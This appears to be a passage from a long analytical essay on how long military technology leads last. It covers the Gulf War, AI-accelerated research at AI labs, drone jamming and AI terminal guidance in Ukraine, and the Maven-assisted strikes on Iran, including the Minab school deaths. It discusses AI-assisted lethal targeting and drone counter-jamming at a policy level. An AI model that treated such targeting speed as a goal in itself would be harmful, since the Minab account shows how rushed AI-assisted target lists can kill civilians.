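Stephen Biddle, whose wider theory puts skill ahead of equipment, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone could not explain the coalition's low losses in the Gulf War. He studied a battle on 26 February 1991 in which American cavalry destroyed an Iraqi armored force with very few losses. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop tank shells and made the positions easier to see. The Iraqis had also failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so many crews were not in their vehicles when the Americans arrived. Computer simulations suggested that American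 losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had avoided these errors, or if the Americans had lacked advantages such as thermal sights. Biddle concluded that new technology had made Iraq's mistakes far more damaging.

One reply is that a single tank battle is weak evidence about the air campaign, which had been wearing down the Iraqi army for more than five weeks. Many Iraqi soldiers had deserted before the ground attack began. American technology was therefore partly responsible for the Iraqis' poor morale and bad positions, although bombing does not explain why they piled up sand instead of digging. Biddle's argument seems stronger as a warning against using this war to predict others, because the same weapons would probably have produced a smaller advantage against a well-trained Soviet army, which could also have used nuclear weapons.

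### How long the lead took and how long it lasted

The radar aircraft and missile were first used in war 16 years after Strom's idea, and the tank-hunting submunitions 28 years after it. The United States also needed time to build up its stock of guided weapons, which made up about two-thirds of the air munitions it used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Copying these weapons was slow too. China revised its military strategy in 1993, largely in response to the Gulf War, and had accurate conventional missiles by the 2000s. Iran hit individual buildings on an American base in Iraq in January 2020, 29 years after the Gulf War. Stealth took longer to spread. China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117. DARPA has since revived the Assault Breaker approach to help recover an advantage that planners feared they had lost to Russia and China, according to Aviation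 Week's *DARPA Revives Cold War Breakthrough For Russia and China War Scenario*.

The American lead might have ended sooner if the Soviet Union had survived. It collapsed in December 1991, ten months after the Gulf War, and for years afterward no other rival had both the money and the motive to catch up.

### The Third Offset and Scharre's case against another long lead

In 2014 the Pentagon announced a third offset strategy to counter Chinese and Russian numerical advantages with robotics, autonomy and AI. Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that it will not give the United States the kind of lead it had in stealth and precision weapons.

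His reason in the case of drones is that cheap ones need no special technology and the United States is bad at making them. Ukraine builds four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. A Chinese company dominates the hobby market from which small military drones developed. This is good evidence against an American lead, but it does not rule out a Chinese one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Drone Revolution That Isn't* questions whether drones are revolutionary at all, pointing out that precision weapons did not remove the need for ground troops in Iraq or Afghanistan.

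Scharre estimates that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. Private companies develop the technology and sell it around the world, so other armed forces soon get similar tools. He thinks that restricting chips, copying and the release of new models could extend a three-month lead to 18 months. Even an 18-month lead would be unremarkable by past standards. Biddle found that the average technology gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years.

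Scharre adds that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. In the 1920s and 1930s all the major powers had access to tanks and aircraft, but some used them much better than others. This weakens his case against expecting another large lead, because even if two countries had equally good AI models, one could still fight much better than the other. In his 2015 Senate testimony, *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, he had said that a small edge in capability can lead to "dramatically different outcomes" in war.

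Scharre's estimate of the gap also depends on models that outsiders can test. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed releasing some of their most capable models for fear that attackers would misuse them. A government with early access to such a model could have a larger lead than public comparisons suggest, much as the United States had the F-117 for five years before admitting that it existed.

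## How fast an AI improvement can become military strength

A secret AI model on a company's computers has no effect in battle until soldiers, weapons or intelligence analysts use it. The F-117, by contrast, was a finished weapon that the Air Force could have used at any time in the five years it stayed secret. People who expect sudden leads think putting a new model into military use could take days, because much of the necessary equipment is already in place. Skeptics think it takes years, by which time the rival will have a similar model.

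### The case for a sudden lead

Britain waited more than two years for its second dreadnought battleship, but an air force with 10,000 drones could send all of them a better targeting program in one night. The drones would already be in the field with trained crews, so no new factory would alert a rival. For the largest AI models, which need large computers to run, the limit is how many computers a government can take over. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, suggest tracking how long a state would need to turn its computers to a national purpose. They interviewed senior national security figures for the paper.

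An AI improvement can also stay secret. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to detect a discovery made inside a small data center. Earlier discoveries have been kept secret too. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered it and kept it to itself for years before anyone described it in public.

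AI companies already hold back their best models for a time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Outsiders learned of them in November because Anthropic had given access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining how the company sped up its AI development might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A government working on weapons would have stronger reasons for secrecy and would not need to give outside evaluators access.

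One general AI model may raise many abilities together, whereas a navy that improved its gunnery in 1906 did not get better at breaking codes. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time, so whoever passes one threshold first may pass many first. The rival would then need several counters at once. The pattern has exceptions, and Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

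A small advantage might also have a large effect. Suppose one side's planning software can reliably predict the results of ten successive decisions and the other's can predict only eight. The first side can set a trap that looks attractive until the ninth decision. The second side will fall into it and can't set the same trap in return. Pruet and colleagues argue from this kind of reasoning that military options could expand suddenly as computing power grows. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how many decisions it takes for traps in real campaigns to become apparent.

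### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best-documented argument for sudden leads is that AI now helps to improve AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

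The earlier pace was already fast. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best models' scores on a similar index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. If the two results can be combined, Anthropic is now improving its models three to four times as fast as the best models were improving before that date. The comparison is rough because one index covers only a single company.

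By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. It was not fully autonomous in any area. Staff with access to the best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate and progress had only doubled, something other than staff time would be limiting research. It seems more likely that people overestimate their own gains, though both could be true.

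OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks after METR's assessment, gives figures for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own:

| Research task | Agents' estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
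| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some of the rise may be due to researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models. It also puts the best models' gains on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is only 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

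The evidence for a doubling therefore comes from one company, and Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident in the latest one. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully direct its own improvement less than a year away. A forecast for military purposes is weaker still, because METR measured well-specified tasks and an enemy tries to make the task badly specified.

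### The American lead over China

The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security publication, reported assessments in mid-2026 that the best openly available Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told the publication that China also has unreleased models. American companies have them too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

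When the leader in AI speeds up, each month of its lead represents a larger difference in capability. Suppose a leader seven months ahead doubles its speed and the rival does not. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made 12. The difference in capability has grown from 7 months of progress at the old pace to 19. The rival is only nine and a half months behind by the calendar, because the leader passed the rival's present level two and a half months into the year. A government that tracked only the calendar gap would therefore miss most of the change. The difference in capability stops growing if the rival speeds up as much, which it might do by using similar AI tools.

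### A century of science in ten years

Pruet and colleagues describe a much larger acceleration. In their scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now, so the field makes a century's worth of progress in the next ten years. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and they deter an attack only if they are hard to find. Before the last submarine was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years of progress beyond what was once expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

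The scenario shows how badly a tenfold acceleration would fit with the way navies plan, but it gives no reason to expect one. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of the same size for chemistry and materials science, 250 years of progress in 25. The fastest rate of progress METR thought plausible at Anthropic was about three times the earlier rate, in a field where most experiments run on computers. Undersea sensing research, by contrast, needs instruments, ships and trials in real water. A navy would then have to build and deploy the sensors, and even then they might not expose enough submarines to threaten a country's deterrent.

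According to Pruet and colleagues, if AI capabilities grow gradually as a country adds resources, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If capabilities jump, that state has a stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI projects first. This matches Powell's model, where a ten-point jump in military strength caused a war and five small steps did not. Pruet and colleagues add that a government is less likely to attack if it merely believes it has time to respond. They suspect that uncertainty about AI has produced "a period of false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations because experts disagree about the need for them.

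### Why armed forces absorb AI slowly

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an organization that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The Cipher Brief makes the same argument about China, calling a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage.

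Much of that time goes into ordinary work. Someone has to get the model onto secure networks, clean up the data it will use, test whether an enemy can trick it and decide who may act on its output. Older command systems were not designed for software that changes every few months. Officers then have to train with the model and rewrite their doctrine, an army's agreed methods of fighting.

The need for a network connection is another obstacle. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI systems work only while they are online, and an enemy will try to cut the connection. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so the military cannot build the company's models into weapons or equipment that troops carry. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which is meant to produce AI that works with poor communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

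METR's evidence of acceleration concerns very large models in data centers, but the programs that an air force could copy to 10,000 drones overnight are small ones that run on board. This difference weakens the case for sudden leads. A large model could help engineers write a better small one, but they would still have to test the result on the drone.

Politics can also interrupt a military's access to commercial models. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) described the Pentagon's plan to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks, and called for doctrine on how far AI may shape a commander's decisions. Anthropic had been the first company to deploy a leading model on classified networks, under a $200 million contract. It then refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic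 surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Even targeting software that works perfectly is limited by the supply of weapons. If it finds twice as many targets, an army with the same number of missiles will run out sooner. Weapon stocks grow slowly, as American stocks of guided weapons did after the Gulf War. Factories matter much less for breaking into computers, analyzing intelligence or planning operations, so a sudden lead is more plausible in those areas than in tank or missile warfare.

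In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) expects organization, culture and doctrine to help determine how AI changes the military balance. These factors are usually cited as reasons to expect gradual change, but some organizations use AI better than others. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

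Slow organizations also take a long time to defend themselves. In 1994 a mathematician published a method that a future quantum computer could use to break widely used codes. In 2016 the American standards agency announced a competition for replacement codes. Pruet and colleagues note that even if trusted replacements had been available quickly, organizations would have needed many years to adopt them.

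### RAND's four competitions

How fast an AI improvement can become military strength depends on what an army wants AI to do. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides warfare into competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber attack and cyber defense. It advises American forces to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

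One finding is that AI favors quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller force of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under this law, 95 drones would each need to be 100 times as effective to match 950, because they are outnumbered ten to one and 10² is 100. The law assumes that every drone can find and shoot at any enemy drone, which is seldom possible in a real battle. If numbers do matter this much, factories matter too, and better software would help most when a military already has the drones to run it.

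RAND's advice on hiding and finding favors the side that hides. AI can search through more images and signals than people can, but an army can also use it to produce decoys and false signals. A state with a sudden lead in finding targets might not know whether the ones it had found were real, a doubt that would have mattered greatly to Kaysen in 1961.

The advice on command favors decentralization through *mission command*, which means telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how. This would help units that have lost contact with headquarters, but it depends on well-trained junior officers, and training them takes longer than updating software.

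For cyber operations, RAND advises building resilience, the ability to keep working after an attack gets through. Forces may need resilience because attack is getting easier, so the advice does not mean that RAND expects defense to win. A cyber attacker can turn a better model into results faster than any other user in these four competitions.

### How long a window would last

A simple calculation can combine these delays. This illustration is not taken from the works above, and all its numbers are assumptions except the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models.

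Count the months from the day the leader makes its discovery. The leader fields the new capability at month F. The rival can close the window in either of two ways:

- It makes the same discovery L months after the leader and fields its own version G months after that.
- It learns of the leader's capability at month D and has a counter ready C months later.

The window lasts until the earlier of these, so its length in months is

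**min(L + G, D + C) − F**

A result of zero or less means that no window opens.

| Case | L | F | G | D | C | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New hardware, secret until fielded | 7 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| New hardware, seen at month 6 | 7 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Update to deployed systems, used at once | 7 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Same update, secret until month 10 | 7 | 0.25 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 11.75 |
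| Same secret update, but the rival can also update in a week | 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Same secret update, but testing and approval take a year | 7 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

With new hardware, the leader fields its equipment at month 18 and the rival fields its own version at month 25, before a counter would be ready at month 30. The leader therefore has an advantage for seven months. Because both sides take 18 months to field the equipment, slow procurement delays this window without shortening it, as long as the rival is equally slow and learns nothing early. In this example, The Cipher Brief's view that a short lead is meaningless holds for the first year and a half, but not for the next seven months. If the rival notices the program at month 6, perhaps from a factory or a test flight, its counter is ready just as the leader's equipment arrives.

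The leader can start using the update within a week because the equipment is already in the field. If it does so at once, the rival sees the effects and counters them two months later, a pace that armies in Ukraine have sometimes matched. Keeping the update secret until month 10 extends the lead to nearly 12 months. Keeping it secret past month 11 doesn't extend the lead further, because the rival fields its own version at month 13 anyway.

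For most of those 12 months, the leader could attack but has not. Once it attacks, the rival learns of the capability and still needs two months to counter it. Secrecy mainly lets the leader choose when those two months begin. But the leader could use a capability the whole time if it works without the victim noticing, such as reading a rival's messages.

How long the advantage lasts also depends on the rival's deployed equipment. If the rival can also update its systems in a week, the leader's military advantage ends at month 7.25, even if the rival never learns the leader's secret. Drones and networks that are ready for new software therefore partly protect a state against leads it can't see. But the seven-month figure comes from models that outsiders can use. Chinese companies can't train on the output of a secret model, so they might take longer to match it.

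The formula gives the length of a window but not the size of the advantage. An update that slightly improves aim might open a long window that nobody would risk a war over. The formula also assumes that both sides' dates are fixed. In practice, a rival that has seen nothing by month 9 can't tell a hidden lead from no lead. If the lead exists, a preventive attack would already be too late to stop it. A government that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to act earlier, while the other side's research is still under way and the evidence is weaker.

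## AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Two current wars provide a check on some of these assumed delays. In Ukraine, two large armies have been copying and countering each other's drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States used AI to prepare the strikes that opened the war against Iran, a much weaker state, on 28 February 2026.

### Jamming and the answers to it

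*Jamming* means blocking a radio receiver with noise or false signals. In Ukraine, it made Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell and one of the best American weapons there, largely ineffective. Ukraine received the shells in March 2022, and a year later they suddenly began to miss, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. A confidential Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells, which Kyiv Post described, found that the hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent that August. The August figure is uncertain because gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody saw where many of them landed, the Sun Journal reported. The Ukrainian military stopped using the shells because of the drop, two artillery commanders said in The Japan Times (2024).

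Jamming also affected small drones. An FPV (first-person-view) drone carries explosives, and its pilot steers it into the target while watching video from its camera. In 2023 most FPV drones received commands on frequencies around 868 and 915 megahertz, so jammers could concentrate there. By 2025 drone makers were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers and officials. Jammers then had to block a range of 900 megahertz instead of about 50, and there were never enough of them to cover the whole front.

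A more radical answer to jamming was to replace the drone's radio link with a cable, which cannot be jammed. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian FPV drones that trailed a hair-thin glass fiber back to the pilot. Ukrainian engineers had a copy a week later, but using such drones in large numbers took much longer. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fiber-optic drone in 2022 but found the cable far too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 meters. Large-scale production of the fiber began only in 2024–2025. By his account, the company had built such a drone about two years before Russian troops were seen using them, which fits Scharre's argument that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.

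Fiber-optic drones defeated some defenses that had worked until then. Ukrainian medics had put jammers on their ambulances, but a participant in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* recalled that these drones again made it very difficult to reach the wounded. Some units now send a fiber-optic drone ahead to destroy the enemy's jammer and follow it with ordinary radio-controlled ones. But the cable is heavy and catches on trees, so in the woods of Russia's Kursk region the drones had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. By mid-2026 a 50-kilometer spool cost about $2,500, up from $300, while a whole radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350 (The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*).

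### AI guidance in the last stretch of flight

AI offered a way around jamming that didn't require a cable. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot flies the drone by radio and picks the target. Software on board then recognizes the target in the camera image and steers the drone toward it over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian units began to use this widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. One pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometers away without it.

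By the usual estimate, terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent (Freedberg 2025, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*). A unit needs about seven drones per hit at a 15 percent hit rate, but only about 1.3 at 75 percent. The software would then be worth buying even if it made each drone nearly five times as expensive.

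How much terminal guidance helps depends on how often drones hit their targets without it. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30–50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, which cites Reuters. If the true rate was 40 percent, AI guidance nearly doubled it. These are battlefield estimates, and the comparison may be unfair because only 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance at first, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and the units that got those drones may also have had the best pilots.

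These drones are far from fully autonomous. An operator generally still has to identify the target, and people have to retrain the software for new conditions (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Nets and branches therefore still provide some protection against drones that no longer need a radio link.

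Even so, AI tracking is spreading to larger weapons. In three months of 2026, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, drones with AI tracking and a range of over 200 kilometers, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

### The Lancet record

Russia's best-documented drone is the Lancet, a *loitering munition*, which is a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, cites about 2,800 Lancet strikes and a claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent. Each Lancet cost $30,000 to $35,000 and often attacked equipment worth millions. Ruzic argues that sanctions pushed Russia toward cheap weapons and quick upgrades, with the manufacturer fixing problems within weeks of hearing from operators. In Ruzic's view, this approach works better in war than slow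 Western procurement.

The hit rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Ruzic dates the count to mid-2024, but it comes from a Russian report of January 2025, which Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* breaks down:

| Recorded result | Lancets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51% |
| Result not confirmed | 417 | 15% |
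| Remainder, presumably misses | 207 | 7% |
| Total | 2,806 | |

The low number of recorded misses suggests that many failed flights were never counted. The Lancet data come from Lostarmour, a tracking website that is pro-Russian, according to Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine*. Some of the recorded successes are doubtful too. A Ukrainian officer told researchers that he had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times while it was still working (Forbes, *Spiking The Guns*, 2024).

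Changes over time are more informative than the hit rate because the same website recorded them throughout. Lancet strikes peaked at 303 in May 2024. They fell from 180 in August to 24 in November, according to Kulakova's *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%*, which was published before November ended. Strikes fell because Ukrainian pilots were using cheap, specially adapted FPV drones to ram or blow up the reconnaissance drones that found targets for the Lancet. Ukraine had not found a way to stop the Lancet itself. A Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone this way in February 2024, so the method took about nine months to have a large effect.

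Russia kept using Lancets, and Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* later reported more than a thousand further uses. But the manufacturer's quick fixes had not prevented the drop in 2024, probably because the weak point was a different aircraft.

### How long each advantage lasted

| Advantage | When it began or peaked | What reduced it | How long it held |
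| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine's GPS-guided shells | March 2022 | Russian jamming, from March 2023 | About 12 months |
| Russia's fiber-optic drones | March 2024 | Ukrainian copies | A week to the first copy, but many months to large numbers |
| Russia's Lancets | May 2024 | Attacks on their reconnaissance drones | About 6 months |
| Ukraine's defense against long-range drones | February 2025, when it stopped 98% | Larger and better Russian attacks; 80% stopped in October 2025 | About 8 months |
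| Ukraine's AI terminal guidance | Wide use from 2025 | Camouflage, in part | Still in heavy use in September 2026 |

Small changes, such as a new frequency or a different circuit board, stay effective for weeks. One of Molloy's interviewees said that reviewing developments every few months was too slow because something changed every week. Developers of long-range drones make major modifications every four to six weeks. An entirely new method usually stays effective for six months to a year, mainly because the other side needs time to mass-produce a counter. The two months assumed for a counter in the window calculation would therefore be about right for a software patch but too short for something like fiber-optic control.

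The overall lead has changed in less than a year. In 2024 drones helped Ukraine make up for Russia's larger army, but by July 2025 Re: Russia (2025) described Russia as dominating the air with drones and missiles. Rob Lee, an American expert on the Russian military, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap in 2025 without overtaking Ukraine. By May 2026 Ukraine was clearly ahead again, partly because of software. Russian units had also lost access to the Starlink satellite network, and in four months Russia's new drone force had recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted.

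Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army could keep its methods secret for long, because the enemy could recover the wrecks of drones used at the front. Russian engineers wrote technical reports on captured Bumblebees, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance. Anyone with a receiver tuned to the right frequency could also watch the video from older analog radio-controlled drones while they were in flight.

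### Whether drones favor attack or defense

On the ground, drones have mostly helped the defender. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters, in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), that tanks no longer enter open fields because drones would hit them repeatedly. In April 2026 Russia gained 141 square kilometers and, by the Ukrainian defense minister's count, lost 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, about 250 per square kilometer. When thick fog grounded Ukrainian reconnaissance drones near Pokrovsk in November 2025, a column of Russian vehicles made an attack that would normally have been suicidal.

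Drones have also helped attackers, mostly by cutting off supplies. The Institute for the Study of War reported that during Russia's advance on Pokrovsk in 2025, Russian drones made the roads behind Ukrainian lines so dangerous that supplies and reinforcements had to take other routes. One medical facility attributed 70 percent of injuries in the area to FPV drone attacks along highways. Because the same drones can stop an assault or cut off a garrison's supplies, they belong in the row of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive weapons can't be told apart.

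Far behind the front, the attacker has the advantage, at least against a country as large as Russia. Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and about 7,000 in March 2026. Between January and May 2026 it hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries and put more than a third of the country's refining capacity out of action. Only about 10 percent of Ukrainian drones reach well-defended targets, according to a study by the British defense institute RUSI, summarized in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. But Russia has too many sites to defend them all, so Ukraine attacks the less defended ones, much as an attacker would go around the half-built wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example.

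Ukraine has used cheap interceptor drones to get closer to defending everything. It stopped 80 percent of Russia's long-range drones in October 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace, and 92 percent in May 2026, according to Molloy. One common interceptor costs about $2,300, while the drone it destroys costs at least $35,000. If one interceptor in three succeeds, Ukraine spends about 20 cents on interceptors for each dollar's worth of drones it destroys. This estimate excludes the cost of radars, crews and damage from drones that get through.

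### The opening strikes on Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They chose many of these targets with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls that pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

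Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and analysts are supposed to check its labels. For each target, Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an officer can order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

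Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside Maven, helped suggest targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance, according to a Washington Post report that Hvylya summarizes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that people always made the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (RTÉ). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well Maven had performed, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials.

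Maven was one reason the first day was so intense, but advance planning was another. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven was available throughout, yet the number of targets struck on the first day was about three times that average. Planners could prepare for the first day while Iran was not yet shooting back. They could have done the same with older methods and more staff.

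Officials wanted strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran was still able to retaliate. An Army report that CBS News reviewed for *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the retaliation in the opening hours as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of it. But on 1 March a drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced that it was safe to leave the bunkers. No radar had detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

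Iranian drones did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, and Ukraine sent more than 200 drone pilots to the region to help stop them. In September the United States was still bombing southern Iran despite a supposed ceasefire (Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*). The AI-assisted U.S. strikes were very destructive on the first day of the war but did not end it quickly.

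### The school in Minab

Two of the missiles fired on the first day hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described a series of mistakes:

- The building stood on land that had once been part of a naval base, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017 and a painted playground by 2018.
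- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
- Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes in Maven. Some staff expected the software to flag out-of-date information, and it is not clear why they thought it would.
- The Pentagon had cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

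Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the intelligence fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Former military officials also blamed the people who had maintained the database. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, but nothing published so far shows that software made the decision to attack it.

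Palantir's defense is reasonable about the data, but it does not settle whether the system's speed made the error harder to catch, as the officials' account suggests. Palantir has since added a check for signs that a target is invalid, and a check of that kind might have saved the school. A person familiar with the work said the new feature had already caught some anomalies.

The inquiry has been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

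### How far this applies to nuclear-armed rivals

The United States could accept that some of Iran's retaliation would get through because Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it could not accept that from Russia or China. Intercepting "most" of an attack limits the damage when the rest are drones carrying conventional explosives, but a single nuclear warhead could destroy a city. An error like the one at Minab would also pose a different danger in a nuclear first strike. If the database had the wrong location for a missile launcher, the attacker would hit an empty site and the launcher could still fire. Preparing target lists faster would not correct the location, and might leave less time to notice the mistake.

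The speed of the first day's strikes could still frighten a nuclear-armed government. If a rival can quickly prepare 1,000 conventional strikes, the government may worry about its command posts and radars even when its missiles are well hidden. In the 1980s, Soviet officers had a similar fear of American precision weapons.

The quick adaptation in Ukraine offers only limited reassurance to nuclear rivals. Both armies learn fast because they fight every day and can examine each other's wreckage. Rivals at peace can do neither, so a new capability could go unanswered for much longer. A nuclear first strike would be over in hours, so a counter that took six weeks to develop would come too late, and only forces that could already survive the attack would help. Quick adaptation would matter more in a long conventional war between nuclear powers, where an early advantage in software would probably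 fade within a year, as most such advantages have in Ukraine.

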